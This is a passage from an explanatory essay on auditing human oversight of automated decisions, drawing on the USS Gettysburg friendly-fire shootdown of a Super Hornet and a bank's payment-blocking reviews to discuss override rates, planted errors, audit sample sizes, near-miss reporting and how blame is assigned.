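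Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, whereas the investigation listed a Link 16 fault among the cruiser's own deficiencies. Examining the jet's equipment might have helped to decide between the two accounts, but nobody recovered it, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Accounts of the second missile differ as well. The Washington Times reports that it deactivated before impact, but the aircrew said it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this is consistent with The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet. The difference matters to an auditor because the miss would be evidence of a working veto only if the ship's crew aborted the missile, not if it happened to run out of energy.

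The Navy could answer some of these questions from records it has not published. It may be harder to establish whether the tired captain would have held fire if the IFF equipment had worked, or if one colleague had been more insistent, because the data only cover what happened.

### Measures for routine audit

Organisations can also look for problems in ordinary decisions before an accident happens. A common measure is the *override rate*, the share of a system's proposed actions that people refuse or stop. A low rate may mean that the system is usually right, or that nobody is checking it. Organisations can find out which by planting errors among the proposals, as in this invented comparison of two teams that never refuse a correct proposal.

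| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors let through | 0 | 90 |
| Refusals expected from 50 planted errors | 50 | 5 |

Real teams also refuse some correct proposals. Let *o* be the override rate, *p* the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that people refuse and *f* the share of right ones that they refuse. Then

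o = pc + (1 − p)f, so p = (o − f)/(c − f).

The bank can estimate *c* from planted errors and *f* from planted cases known to be correct. If its analysts refuse 3% of all proposals, 60% of planted errors and 1% of planted correct cases, then *p*, the share of proposals that are wrong, is 0.02/0.59, or about 3.4%. In 10,000 proposals, about 340 are wrong and 136 of those get through. The estimate is sensitive to *f*. If analysts actually refuse 2.5% of correct proposals, *p* is only about 0.9%. The estimate will also be misleading if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

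Time per approval is easier to measure, but an average can hide approvals that were too quick. An analyst who spends two seconds on half of her cases and 38 seconds on the other half averages 20 seconds. The bank should count the approvals that took less time than anyone needs to read the case, and check whether she misses more planted errors when she is quick. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, because experienced people can recognise some cases at a glance.

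Two reviewers can agree on most cases by chance. If each independently refuses a random 2% of cases, they will agree on about 96% of all cases (0.98² + 0.02²). Measuring how often reviewers catch planted errors is more informative.

A warship can't safely display a false missile in combat, because the crew might fire at it and hit something else, but it can do so in drills with the firing key at red. Supervisors there need slightly different measures, such as how many veto windows close before anyone examines the track and how many aborts come too late.

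### How many decisions to check

If an audit of *n* randomly sampled, independent decisions finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, the same as for tests with no errors. A sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 decisions without an error. A single error in the sample of 300 raises the bound to roughly 1.6%.

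These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor misses half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%. The decisions must also be independent. If the same faulty rule blocks 300 payments in one night, those decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to 300.

Random samples can miss rare decisions with serious consequences. If the bank blocks 50,000 payments a month and closes 50 accounts, a sample of 300 decisions will contain 0.3 closures on average. The bank should sample the closures separately, or review all 50.

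Missile engagements are rarer still. A ship that fires 20 times in a deployment without a mistake has an upper bound of about 14% on its error rate, which is too high to be reassuring. Reaching 300 engagements would take 15 such deployments, and by then the Navy would have changed the crew and updated the software many times.

Near misses provide more information. The Gettysburg wrongly targeted three aircraft that night, but the military's first announcement mentioned only the one it shot down. Sailors had already described frequent IFF problems, which the strike group left largely unaddressed, and information about the faults was not properly passed up the chain of command. An investigator who had collected such reports from several ships might have found the fleet-wide flaw before anyone fired at a friendly jet.

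Near-miss reports are a poor way to estimate an error rate, because a crew that reports more near misses may only be more honest. Software can help by automatically flagging certain events, such as every friendly aircraft that a ship labels unknown for more than ten seconds. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but it defines these incidents by the harm they cause, so providers would usually not have to report a failure that injures nobody and breaches nobody's rights.

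Simulation can provide more test cases than real engagements can. The Navy could replay the Gettysburg's recorded data through the corrected software to see whether the jets now appear as friendly. It could then vary the delays in IFF replies, or change the watch halfway through, and test how real crews respond. But even 3,000 simulated raids without a wrong shot would provide little evidence of how the system would perform under a combination of faults that the programmers hadn't imagined.

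### Who gets the blame

After an accident, blame often falls on the person nearest the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas an operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation.

Eyer feared that the Navy would treat Hodges as a "sacrificial captain" and leave wider problems unaddressed. The findings only partly support this fear. According to them, the captain was most to blame, but action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shots. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, also wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's total risk. Reports that the Navy "relieved" Hodges in January 2025 are easy to misread as meaning he was fired, because the Navy uses that word for any handover of command. According to *Commander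 of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025), officials said he left under regular circumstances.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the Navy shared out the consequences fairly. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes an official who said the measures ranged from making sailors requalify for their watch duties to procedures under military law, but who would not publish the results. This secrecy may protect individuals, but it also had a drawback. Air Force Times reports that an account by one of the pilots reached social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability and of action to prevent a repeat.

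Fear of blame also makes records worse, since people who expect punishment have a reason to leave things out. The American military tries to reduce this fear by keeping safety inquiries separate from command investigations. In a transcript from a U.S. Marine Corps (2018) investigation, an officer tells a witness that statements to the aviation safety board are privileged, and that the command investigating the same accident cannot change this. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy likewise started a command investigation, a review of the strike group and a separate study by its safety centre, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025).

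Witnesses can be protected without excusing everyone. A reviewer can ask what information, time and authority each person had, starting with the engineers who released the software and the commanders who cut the training. The captain of the Gettysburg had seconds or minutes to judge the tracks, but longer to find out that his IFF equipment was unreliable. The investigation concluded that he could have understood and reduced that risk. An engineer who knowingly delivered faulty software without a warning would have had even more time.

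An audit comes too late to change the decision it examines, however good the records are. The bank can release a blocked payment the next morning, but the Navy could not undo its first missile hit. An audit may also come too late for the next decision, as it did for the crew of the second jet. Other ships with the same IFF flaw were at sea during the investigation, so a navy that finds a shared fault should warn other crews at once instead of waiting for the final report.
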